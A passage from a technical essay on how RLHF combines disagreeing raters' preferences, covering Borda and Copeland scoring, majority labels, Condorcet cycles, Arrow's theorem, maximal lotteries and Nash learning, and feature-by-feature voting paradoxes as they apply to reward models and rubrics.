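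The same point applies to averages. If each rater values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, A and B each average one half. C's average is higher if raters value their second choice above one half and lower if they value it below, but the comparisons don't show which is true. A high Borda score is evidence that many raters prefer a response to its rivals. Calling this "breadth of acceptance" is misleading if raters think the response is bad and the rivals are worse.

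Some critics object to the compromise even when it is tolerable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two choose the order red, green, blue, and the other three choose blue, red, green. Red has seven pairwise wins, blue six and green two, so Borda picks red although three of the five people like blue best. The paper argues that a model should return the majority's favourite.

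Red wins under Borda only because green is an option. All five people prefer red to green, which raises red's score, but if we remove green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Green helps red in the same way that the padded mixture helped the vague one. A defender of Borda could reply that nobody puts red last, while two people put blue last. That is a reasonable case for red, but if red is the fairer choice for these five people, it should remain so whether or not green is an option.

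Others object that the rule favours blandness. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score. The researchers call this "mediocrity promotion".

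In that example, however, the medium summary wins only 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, which gives it a fitted lead of about 0.013 points. If β is 5 and the summaries start out equally likely, training would raise the medium summary's share of the output only from 33 to 35 per cent. A much larger β would make the model produce it almost every time.

The same researchers found a case of this kind in the Pew data. The survey asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When all answers were sampled equally, the Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was the second or third choice of each of the three political groups. The average estimated reward was highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans. A moderate change in the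 sampling changed the Borda winner.

Borda scoring does not always choose the middle either. Suppose again that half the raters want 30 words and half want 90, and that each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. Candidate lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 120 words. A 30-word answer beats every other candidate for the first half of the raters and a quarter of the candidates for the second half, so its Borda score is 0.625. By symmetry, a 90-word answer has the same score. A 60-word answer beats half the candidates for each group and scores 0.5. Fitting scores to these comparisons would therefore favour 30 or 90 words over the average of 60.

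The rule may choose or reject a compromise because of which other responses the developer sampled, without any evidence about whether raters would be content with it. This is therefore a stronger objection than the fact that the rule compromises.

### When pooling recovers the average

In some cases the fitted order is also the order of average utility, which measures how much raters value each response on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under conditions on how individual raters differ from the average. Write a rater's utility for response y as

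u(y) = ū(y) + ε(y)

where ū(y) is the average over raters and ε(y) is this rater's deviation from it. The deviations must be independent from one response to another, so that knowing how far a rater departs from the average on one response says nothing about how they depart on the next. They must also have the same distribution for every response. A further technical condition is that the difference between two deviations must have some chance of falling within any distance of zero, however small. Normal and uniform distributions both satisfy it.

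The proof compares two responses, y and x, where y has the higher average. The deviations have the same distribution for both, so they favour neither response in a direct comparison, and y wins more than half the time because its average is higher. For the same reason, y beats any third response at least as often as x does. So y has the higher Borda score and, by the theorem above, the higher fitted score.

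These conditions fairly describe random error, where each rater misjudges each response slightly and unpredictably, but not groups who want different things. In the poem example, a rater who values the critique unusually highly also values the encouragement unusually little, so the deviations are not independent. They also have different distributions, because opinions of the critique vary widely while everyone agrees about the mixture. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so pooling may still produce the right order in such a case, but it isn't guaranteed to.

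The fitted reward model can also rank responses wrongly when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, J, K and L. J has a utility of 10 for 60 per cent of raters and 0 for the rest. K has a utility of 3 for 90 per cent of raters, including all those who like J, and 1 for the others. L has a utility of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6 for J, 2.8 for K and 2 for L, and in each pair most raters prefer the response with the higher average. But K's Borda score is 0.65, because it beats L for 90 per cent of raters, while J's is only 0.60. The model therefore ranks K first, even though J has more than twice K's average utility and wins their direct comparison.

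The difference arises because Borda scoring counts places in a ranking, not amounts of utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is the average, over raters, of the proportion of candidates that each rater likes less than that response, with ties counting half. Many raters' utilities may follow something like a bell curve, with most candidates near the middle. A very good response then scores only slightly higher than a fairly good one, because few candidates lie between them. A reward model can therefore undervalue the information about the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that counting places has the benefit of stopping a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

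### A response that everyone ranks lower cannot win

The scores from an unrestricted fit depend on the other candidates, but a Pareto-dominated response never gets the top score. Suppose every rater prefers y to x, so that x is Pareto-dominated. If a rater's ranking is consistent and they prefer x to a third response z, they must also prefer y to z. So y wins at least as often as x against every z, and it wins every direct comparison with x. Therefore y has a higher Borda score than x, and so a higher fitted score.

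Score fitting has this property, called unanimity, but averaging the answers does not. In the drug example, averaging produced the half-answer, which every rater ranked last. With the same three candidates, the full answer and the refusal each have a Borda score of 3/4, and the half-answer has 0.

The guarantee covers only responses that raters have compared. The fit has no information about an answer that the developer never sampled, even if everyone would prefer it. A higher score also doesn't ensure that the model writes y more often than x. In the poem example, training with β at 1 multiplies the ratio of C to D by about 2.9. If the starting model had written D ten times as often as C, the trained model would still write D about 3.5 times as often, even though every rater prefers C. With β at 5, the ratio grows almost 200-fold, so the trained model would write C almost 20 times as often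 as D.

The proof also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, and such a model can rank x above y even when every rater prefers y.

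## Training on the majority's choice between responses

Some developers have several raters judge the same pair of responses and then train only on the choice that most of them made. This makes sense if the raters share a preference and sometimes make mistakes. If each of three raters independently picks the better response 75 per cent of the time, the majority picks it 84 per cent of the time. But a two-to-one vote can also mean that one rater has a different preference, and this information is lost because the majority label is the same whether raters split 51–49 or 99–1.

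Training on the majority's choice changes the fitted scores. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to 100 raters' separate choices between two responses puts their scores 0.04 points apart after a 51–49 split and 4.6 points apart after a 99–1 split. In the first case, the policy formula with β at 5 turns an even starting mix into about 55 to 45. If the data record only the majority's choice, the winner has one win and no losses in both cases. Training then pushes the two scores apart until something stops it, such as a penalty on large scores, so a 51–49 split affects the policy as much as a 99–1 split does.

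### Counting wins instead of votes

The proof that fitted scores follow the Borda order also shows what happens with majority labels. Assume an odd number of raters, so that there are no ties, and replace p(y, z), the share of raters who prefer y to z, with 1 if that share is above one half and 0 if it is below. The condition for the best fit becomes

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = number of responses that y beats in a majority vote

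and the rest of the proof goes through as before. A response therefore scores higher than another exactly when it wins more head-to-head votes. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule, after Arthur Copeland, who described it in seminar notes in 1951. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove the result and call the method "Copeland RLHF".

Their proof assumes that a finite best fit exists, which is often false with majority labels. A Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, never loses, so its score grows without limit unless the fit includes Siththaranjan and colleagues' small penalty on squared scores.

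Majority labels correct some of the Borda rule's odder results. In the earlier example with responses J, K and L, the fitted model ranked K first even though most raters preferred J to both of the others. With majority labels, J comes first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Borda rule respects unanimity but can contradict a consistent majority ranking. The Copeland rule never contradicts such a ranking. It also respects unanimity, because if every rater prefers y to x, then y beats x and everything that x beats, so y has at least one more win than x.

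The poem example shows a drawback of this approach. Suppose 51 of 100 raters accept only the frank critique and the other 49 accept only the encouragement, with the same rankings as before.

| | Borda score | Majority votes won |
|---|---|---|
| A, critique | 0.51 | 3 |
| B, encouragement | 0.49 | 0 |
| C, vague mixture | 0.67 | 2 |
| D, padded mixture | 0.33 | 1 |

Fitting to the separate choices favours the vague mixture, which no rater accepts. Majority labels favour the critique, which 51 raters accept. In this example, majority labels therefore avoid dissatisfying everyone, but they produce the more familiar failure in which a minority loses. The minority loses heavily, because the encouragement ranks last, below even the padded mixture. If two raters changed sides, the encouragement would rank first and the critique last.

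### Who trains on majority labels

Halpern and colleagues write that "many prominent alignment deployments" reduce raters' choices to a majority vote before fitting a model. The eight works they cite include OpenAI's summarization project, two projects by the AI company Anthropic, surveys and academic papers. Xiao and colleagues also mention studies that assume majority-vote labels, citing the datasets HelpSteer and OpenAssistant, but they think most comparisons come from a single rater, because a second opinion on every pair would double the cost. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT supports this view.

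Datasets that collect several judgements per pair don't always use the majority's choice as the label. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference averaged and rounded the ratings, then dropped any pair whose result was zero, such as one rated −1, −1 and 1. A majority vote would have kept that pair and labelled the response two raters chose as the better one. It is therefore unclear how much of the data used to train current models has true majority labels.

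### A majority winner that is nobody's first choice

In the poem example, majority labels avoided the compromise that nobody accepted, but they do not always do so. Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and three raters compare a generic toast (a), a funny one (b), a sentimental one (c) and a very brief one (d).

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | b, funny | c, sentimental | d, brief |
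| Second | a, generic | a, generic | a, generic |
| Third | c, sentimental | b, funny | b, funny |
| Last | d, brief | d, brief | c, sentimental |

The generic toast beats the funny, sentimental and brief toasts by two votes to one each, because each of those has only one rater who prefers it to the generic one. This makes the generic toast the Condorcet winner, although no rater ranks it first. If each rater would accept only their first choice, none would accept it.

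Fitting to the separate choices gives the same ranking, so switching between the two kinds of label would not help these raters. The Borda scores are 0.67 for a, 0.56 for b, 0.44 for c and 0.33 for d, and the numbers of majority wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

The generic toast beats each rival in a majority vote, so it would still win if any of them were removed. The vague mixture C, by contrast, led only because the candidates included a worse version of it. Adding two clumsier versions of the funny toast, ranked just below the original by all three raters, would raise the funny toast's Borda score to 0.73 and put it ahead of the generic toast, but the generic toast would still win every majority vote. The only problem with the generic toast is that no rater finds it good enough. If the raters also accepted their second choices, it would be the only toast acceptable to all three,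 but the majority labels would be the same.

When preferences are single-peaked along one scale, the majority winner is always at least one rater's first choice. Suppose an odd number of raters judge answers of different lengths, and line up the raters by the length each likes best, from shortest to longest. The middle rater's favourite beats any shorter answer, because it gets the votes of that rater and everyone further along the line, who together make up more than half. It beats any longer answer for the same reason. If three raters want 30 words and two want 90, majority labels favour 30 words, whereas the average of the raters' ideals is 54. The toasts do not fit on such a scale, because the generic one would need three immediate neighbours and a point on a line has at most two.

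### When each pair has only one rater

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF already respects majorities. They assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of responses to a prompt, though different raters may judge different pairs, so each recorded choice is automatically the majority label. Under this assumption, they prove that if the choices contain a Condorcet winner, the fitted scores put it first, and that if the choices form a complete, consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. They offer this as a reason RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda rule can contradict majorities.

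The theorem is correct (given the penalty on large scores), but the majority it refers to consists of one rater. Most of the raters in the toast example prefer the generic toast to each alternative. If a rater is chosen at random for each pair, the generic toast has only an 8/27 probability, or about 30 per cent, of winning all three of its comparisons in the records. Otherwise, the records contain a different winner or none. Where a single contractor ranks all the responses to a prompt, as at OpenAI, the scores for that prompt follow that contractor's ranking.

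A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If the same styles of toast come up for hundreds of weddings, judged by different raters, the generic style will win about two-thirds of its comparisons in the training data. Unless the model memorises each wedding separately, it has to fit these pooled win rates, which again results in the Borda rule. The single-rater assumption therefore seems a weak explanation for the success of models whose main strength is generalising.

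Xiao and colleagues say their assumptions are "frequently satisfied in real-world alignment tasks". They support this with the argument about cost and OpenAI's published descriptions of its labelling, but do not test it on a real dataset. They call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because it depends on developers being unable to afford a second rater. They recommend majority labels for developers who can afford one, but leave trials of that method to future work because it needs many more judgements.

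### When the majority contradicts itself

So far the majority's choices have formed a consistent ranking. They need not, even if every rater's choices do. Suppose three raters rank responses E, F and G as follows: the first E, F, G; the second F, G, E; and the third G, E, F. Their answers to three questions are:

| | Is E better than F? | Is F better than G? | Is G better than E? |
|---|---|---|---|
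| Rater 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Rater 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority prefers E to F, F to G, and G to E. This is a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. No rater gave this set of answers, and no consistent rater could, because anyone who prefers E to F and F to G must also prefer E to G. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker treat the cycle as a special case of a wider paradox, in which voters decide several questions separately and the winning combination is one that few or none of them chose.

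A reward model cannot represent the cycle, because E's score would have to be higher than F's, F's higher than G's, and G's higher than E's. Each response wins one majority comparison, so the best fit gives all three the same score, as does fitting to the raters' separate choices. The policy should then keep its starting proportions, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance variation in training would probably leave one response slightly ahead. With β at 1,000, a lead of 0.01 points multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. The model would then nearly always give that response, even though, whichever one it is, two out of three raters prefer a particular alternative.

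How often cycles arise depends on the number of responses and how much the raters have in common. If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, they produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. With a very large number of raters, the figure rises only to about 8.8 per cent. Adding responses has a larger effect. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 result that even with three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the same work for the claim that the probability approaches one as the number of raters grows, but this is not true for three responses ranked at random.

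Random rankings are also a poor model of people who share some tastes. Single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles when the number of raters is odd. A cycle among bad responses does no harm if a better response beats all of them.

### What Arrow's theorem implies for reward models

Writers on RLHF often connect these difficulties with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow proved that, with at least two raters and three responses, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The first, unanimity, requires the collective ranking to place one response above another whenever every rater does. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective order of two responses to depend only on how each rater orders those two. The third rules out a dictator,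 meaning a rater whose preference between any two responses always prevails.

A reward model gives each response a number, so it always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties. If the scores depend only on the raters' rankings, and the method has to work for any set of rankings, it must violate one of the three conditions. Score fitting violates independence with both kinds of label. In the cycle above, E and F have equal scores. If all three raters moved G to last place without changing how they ranked E against F, E would beat both of the others and score higher than F.

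The theorem does not imply that a reward model must choose something that nobody accepts, or something that everyone ranks below an alternative. Its conditions do not involve acceptability, and the Borda and Copeland rules both satisfy unanimity. Majority voting still produces a consistent ranking and meets all three conditions when preferences are single-peaked and the number of raters is odd. The theorem does not apply to a rule that uses ratings of how strongly people feel, though such a rule has to compare one person's ratings with another's. It also does not apply when a developer trains separate models for people who want different things.

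Papers differ in how strongly they apply Arrow's theorem to AI. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it directly to RLHF, together with a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that a rule that accepts all possible rankings and respects unanimity can give at most one person the right to decide even a single matter for themselves. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses Arrow's theorem only as motivation, because the theorem concerns rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous rewards to choices that vary by chance.

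That caution is reasonable when raters choose more consistently the more strongly they feel, since their choices then carry some information beyond rankings. But a reward model's continuous scores still rank the responses, and if raters choose according to fixed rankings, the theorem applies to that ranking. Gârbacea's conclusion, that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values, is sound and more modest than saying that combining them is impossible.

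### A game between two policies

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce a ranking, but a language model needs only a probability for each response. This allows a different answer to cycles. For any two responses, define the majority margin as

M(y, z) = p(y, z) − p(z, y)

so that a two-to-one vote for y gives a margin of 1/3. Now imagine a game in which two players each name a response, and the first player's payoff is the margin of their response over the other's. A player may also choose at random, with any probabilities they like. A maximal lottery is a random choice with an average margin of at least zero against anything the opponent might do.

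With E, F and G, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Against an opponent who always names E, for example, the player ties with E, loses by 1/3 with F and wins by 1/3 with G, and so breaks even on average. If the player instead favoured E, naming it half the time and F and G a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always named G would win by 1/12 on average.

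The maximal lottery gives responses unequal probabilities when the margins between them differ. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, where X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z narrowly beats X, it gives X and Z about 42 per cent each and Y about 15 per cent. An exact copy of Z would only split Z's probability with it, whereas under the standard fit the copy made Y the winner. Halpern and colleagues warn that this protection does not extend to near-copies, which can change the lottery however similar they are. If the developer had kept only majority labels, the three original responses would each get one third, because the labels don't record the size of the margins.

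Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of raters who would prefer the first. Because it doesn't give each response a score of its own, it can represent a cycle. The chance that policy π beats policy π′ is then

P(π beats π′) = average of p(y, z), with y drawn from π and z drawn from π′

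and the aim is to find the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Since both players have the same options, this policy wins at least half its comparisons against every rival. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, it is a maximal lottery. A language model can write too many responses to list, so developers approach the solution by self-play, repeatedly training the policy to beat opponents built from its earlier versions. They usually also penalise both players for drifting from the starting model.

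Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend this approach partly because maximal lotteries are the only random rule that meets suitably adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. They also see it as an advantage that the lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. This happens because a player who always names the Condorcet winner never has a negative margin, and a player who sometimes names anything else loses on average to one who always names the winner.

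In the toast example, however, the maximal lottery always selects the generic toast. The penalty for drift changes this only a little. If the starting model writes all four toasts equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, Nash learning trains a policy that writes the generic toast about 90 per cent of the time.

Choosing at random among the funny, sentimental and brief toasts would give each rater an acceptable toast one time in three, instead of never. If each rater values their first choice at 1, their last at 0, and the generic toast at less than one third, all three would do better on average with the random choice. The random choice still loses to the generic toast, because two of the three raters prefer the generic toast to whichever one comes up. Nash learning has a strong worst-case guarantee about average welfare, but this result can still occur because the method compares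 policies by how often they win votes, not by how much the raters gain.

When the two groups in the poem example are equal in size, any mixture of the critique, the encouragement and the vague response is a maximal lottery. A policy that always writes the vague response therefore qualifies, even though no rater accepts that response. A policy that chooses between the critique and the encouragement by coin toss also qualifies, and every rater accepts half of what it writes.

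## Deciding each feature of a response by majority

Raters can judge one feature of a response at a time, such as whether it should include a warning, instead of comparing whole responses. A developer can then reward the response that has the majority's choice on every feature, but that combination may be one that nobody wanted. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied this problem in elections where voters fill several offices, or decide several propositions, on one ballot.

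### A winning combination with no votes

In their main example, 13 voters each choose a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative, in that order.

| Combination | DDD | RDR | RRD | DDR | DRD | DRR | RRR | RDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Republican wins the presidency by seven votes to six, and Democrats win the other two offices by the same margin. The winning combination is therefore RDD, the only one that nobody chose.

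This result is less alarming than it sounds, because nine of the 13 voters get two of the three winners they wanted and only one gets none. RDD is nobody's first choice, but the votes don't show whether anyone finds it unacceptable, or whether there is a particular alternative that everyone would prefer.

Three voters are enough to produce such a result. If they choose DDR, DRD and RDD, Democrats win all three offices. It cannot happen with only two offices, two candidates for each and an odd number of voters, because more than half the voters back each winner and so at least one voter must have backed both. The share of voters who backed both can still be small. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the NAFTA trade agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Another 36 per cent voted only for NAFTA, and 32 per cent only for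 the budget.

### California's ballots

Brams and colleagues also analysed the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County in November 1990, when California voted on 28 propositions. In the county, 11 propositions passed and 17 failed. No voter was on the winning side of all 28.

This is weak evidence of a problem, and Brams and colleagues call it "no great surprise". There are about 268 million ways to vote yes or no on 28 propositions, so more than 99 per cent of the combinations were bound to get no votes. Abstention made a perfect match even less likely, because between 7 and 16 per cent of voters skipped each proposition. If every voter had voted on all 28 and had a 60 per cent chance of being on the winning side each time, independently of the other propositions, we would expect only about one perfect match in the whole county. If we count only perfect matches, we also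 treat a voter who won 27 times out of 28 as giving the outcome no support.

Three of the propositions, all environmental bond issues, provide a fairer test, since three questions allow only eight combinations. Voters in the county approved two of the bonds and rejected the other. Fewer than 6 per cent had voted for that combination, making it the fifth most common of the eight. 26 per cent had voted for all three bonds and 25 per cent against all three.

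The small number of possible combinations cannot explain this gap. But the ballots record only each voter's favourite. Voters who supported all three bonds may well have preferred two to none, and opponents may have preferred two to three. So a combination with little direct support can beat much more popular ones in a real election, but this result doesn't show that most voters found the winner unacceptable.

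### An answer that everyone ranks last

Majority voting can produce a worse result when a rater's opinion of one feature depends on which other features are present. Suppose a user asks how to strip old paint from a door. Three raters each want exactly one safety warning, because they think several would distract from the important one, but they disagree about which warning is important. All three think an answer with no warning is the worst. Asked about each warning separately, they vote as follows.

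| | Warn about lead? | Warn about fumes? | Warn about fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no |
| Rater 3 | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no |

Every warning loses by two votes to one, so the answer has none. All three raters would prefer any of the other seven combinations, so every alternative Pareto-dominates this answer. If the raters had compared whole answers, neither the Borda rule nor the Copeland rule could have chosen it.

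The votes mislead because rater 1 votes against the fumes warning assuming that the answer will mention lead. If it doesn't, rater 1 would want the fumes warning. Voting theorists call preferences separable when a voter's choice on each issue doesn't depend on the outcome of the others, and these preferences are not separable.

One partial remedy is to hold the votes in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. Raters who knew that the answer had no warning about lead or fumes would all vote for the fire warning, so the answer would contain at least one warning. The order of the votes might then decide which one. Xia, Conitzer and Lang show in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* that this remedy can fail badly if voters know one another's preferences and vote strategically. With ten yes/no issues and at least 201 voters, the winner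 can be a combination that every voter likes less than any of 969 others, out of 1,024.

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a general test for this kind of failure. If an odd number of raters all obey some rule in their choices, majority voting on each feature is certain to obey it only if the rule can be written as a list of conditions that each involve at most two features. "Never include both a joke and a condolence" passes the test. If one majority wanted a joke and another wanted a condolence, at least one rater would have wanted both and so broken the rule. "Include at least one of these three warnings" fails, because it involves three features and cannot be split into smaller conditions.

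### The median of each feature

In a geometric version of the warnings example, the raters choose how much emphasis to give each warning, from 0 to 1. Their ideal points are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). When preferences on each feature are single-peaked, majority voting selects the median of the raters' preferred values. For each warning, those values are 0, 0 and 1, so the median is 0 and the result is (0,0,0).

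This point is at distance 1 from each rater's ideal. The mean of the ideals, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is closer to each of them, at distance √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.82. If raters prefer whatever is closer to their ideal, all three prefer the mean. Majority-seeking therefore produces a dominated answer here, while mean-seeking does not.

The mean of the ideals always lies in their convex hull, but Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, note that the feature-by-feature median can fall outside the hull when there are three or more features. With two features and an odd number of voters, the median is never dominated. The median also has the advantage that raters cannot pull it closer to their own ideals by exaggerating, as they can with the mean. Another advantage is that its average squared distance from the ideals is never more than twice the mean's, and in this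 example it is 1.5 times as large.

The geometric example depends on partial warnings being possible. If each warning must be either present or absent, the answer without warnings is at distance 1 from every rater, while an answer with one warning is at distance 0 from one rater and about 1.41 from the other two. If raters judged by distance alone, two of the three would prefer no warning to the wrong one, and the answer without warnings would not be dominated. It was dominated in the earlier example because the raters cared about having at least one warning.

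### Counting matches

Suppose each rater gives a response one point for every feature that matches their own choice. The combination chosen by feature-by-feature majority always has the highest total, because each feature adds to the total separately and adds most when it takes the value that the majority chose. Brams and colleagues prove this for three offices, using a score that also subtracts a point for each mismatch but ranks the combinations in the same order. In the 13-voter example, the majority combination, RDD, has 21 matches, while the three most popular combinations, DDD, RDR and RRD, have 20 each.

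Averaging the raters' scores can therefore give the same result as majority voting. A developer might have each rater score responses by adding up points for their features, then pick the response with the best average. This method is mean-seeking, but if all the features carry equal points, it picks the same combination of features as the majority-seeking method.

This agreement is reassuring if raters value responses by the number of matches. Any response they all preferred to the winner would then have a higher total, so the winner cannot be Pareto-dominated. The same is true if some features matter more than others, provided that all raters give them the same weights and the developer uses those weights in the total. In the paint example, however, the answer without warnings has six matches out of nine and an answer with one warning has five. Counting matches then favours the answer that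 everyone ranks last, because the count leaves out how much the raters want at least one warning.

Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, show that a dominated combination can win even when preferences are separable. In their example, three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with candidates A and B for each post. Each voter prefers A for two posts and B for the third, which is a different post for each voter and matters more to them than the other two together. A wins every post by two votes to one, but every voter would rather B had won all three, because they would then get their choice for the post they care about most. If that choice is worth 3 points to a voter and each of the other two is worth 1, everyone gets 2 points when A wins every post and would get 3 if B did.

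The paint example can work the same way. Suppose each rater wants one of the three warnings and sees the other two as clutter, whatever else the answer contains, but would put up with both to get the one they want. A majority still rejects each warning, although all three raters would prefer an answer with all three warnings to an answer with none.

Benoît and Kornhauser also prove that, among rules that fill each post using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that post, only a dictatorship never elects a dominated combination. In a dictatorship, one voter's favourites win every post. The result holds when there are at least three posts with two or more candidates each, or two posts of which at least one has three or more candidates. To meet this standard, a rule must avoid dominated combinations for every possible set of separable preferences, so the theorem shows that failures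 are possible, not that they are common.

No counting rule can fix this, because separate votes don't record how much each post matters to each voter. Voters with the same favourites for each post can rank the combinations differently if they care most about different posts. An average of the voters' own weighted scores, which include importance, would have chosen the three Bs.

### Majorities that reject their own decisions

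Voting on features can also leave most raters unhappy with the overall result, which is known as Anscombe's paradox. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three issues. Two voters say yes to everything, and each of the other three says yes to a different single issue. All three issues pass by three votes to two, but those last three voters, a majority, each disagree with two of the decisions. If voters care about the number of issues decided their way, these three would prefer to reverse all three decisions.

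Two voters get everything they wanted, so some voters do endorse this outcome. It is closer to the familiar failure in which one group wins and another loses, except that here the majority loses.

The paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the separate issues average at least 75 per cent. For it to occur, more than half the voters must each agree with less than half the decisions. Even if the remaining voters agreed with every decision, the majorities would average below 75 per cent. In the five-voter example they average 60 per cent. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that the paradox also cannot occur if every two voters differ on fewer than 41 per cent of the issues, and that the guarantee gets stronger as voters' opinions get closer together.

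When the questions are logically connected, separate majorities can contradict one another, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
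| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority rejects liability itself. Condorcet cycles arise in a similar way, and Grandi shows that both problems involve a rule connecting three judgements.

A developer could run into this problem with a policy of refusing any request that is dangerous and has no legitimate purpose. A majority of raters might call a request dangerous, and a different majority might see no legitimate purpose in it, although only one rater in three thinks both and would refuse. The model learns to refuse if the developer applies the policy to the majority's answers to those two questions, but learns to comply if the developer asks the raters directly whether to refuse. A model trained on all three majority labels gets contradictory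 targets.

### Attribute ratings

Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA on majority labels for separate attributes. According to *LaMDA* (2022), five crowdworkers judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, and a response received each label if at least three of them said yes. For safety, three crowdworkers checked each response against a list of objectives. The response counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of the three saw no violation. Google trained LaMDA to predict these labels, then used the predictions to discard unsafe candidate responses and rank the rest.

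The safety rule has the same structure as the paint example. If all three crowdworkers think a response is unsafe, but each objects under a different objective, a majority of raters see no violation under each objective, so the response counts as safe although no rater thinks it is. This follows from the rule, and how often it happens would depend on how often raters saw different problems in the same response.

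The quality labels don't have this weakness. If a crowdworker didn't find a response sensible, Google automatically counted that person's answers on the other two attributes as no, and a response had to be specific before it could be interesting. Anyone who called a response interesting had therefore also called it sensible and specific, so if a response got all three labels, at least three of the five crowdworkers had each approved it on every attribute.

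The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on *HelpSteer2* learns the mean numerical rating for each of five attributes, not the majority's choice. Some of these ratings describe a response without judging it. A verbosity rating records how wordy a response is, not whether the rater wanted it shorter. A developer who combines the five ratings into one reward chooses, by setting the weights, whether wordiness counts for or against a response. For NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters gave their preference between whole responses, which avoids separate votes on features.

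*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another NVIDIA project, required more than a majority. The researchers used a language model to extract yes/no principles, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", from raters' written comments on each response. They kept a principle only if every other rater of that response had raised a similar one. This reduced about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, which they used to train reward models.

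The researchers wanted to exclude one person's idiosyncratic views, and accepted that they would also lose some correct criticisms. But if three raters each find a different serious fault in a response, this filter removes all three complaints, so the training data contain no criticism of a response that every rater criticised. As with LaMDA, this is an inference from the procedure, not a reported case.

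### Rubric items

Developers increasingly train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. A judge, usually another model, checks which criteria a response meets. The reward is commonly the sum of the points for those criteria, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026). This reward has the same additive form as counting matches, and responses that meet quite different criteria can get the same total.

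A reward can be additive without anyone having voted on the features. If one expert writes the rubric and chooses the weights, the total reflects that expert's view, and there is no disagreement between raters to combine. The rubric can also state a condition that separate votes would miss, such as "includes at least one safety warning". A judge can assess that item in isolation, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends for every rubric item.

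*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the accuracy of possible judges by comparing their verdicts on each criterion with the majority verdict of a reference panel. The panel votes on whether a response meets the criterion, not on whether the criterion is desirable.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, combines raters' preferences one criterion at a time. About 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for responses to sensitive prompts, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that a response meets contributes to its score the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion, and the score is the sum of these contributions.

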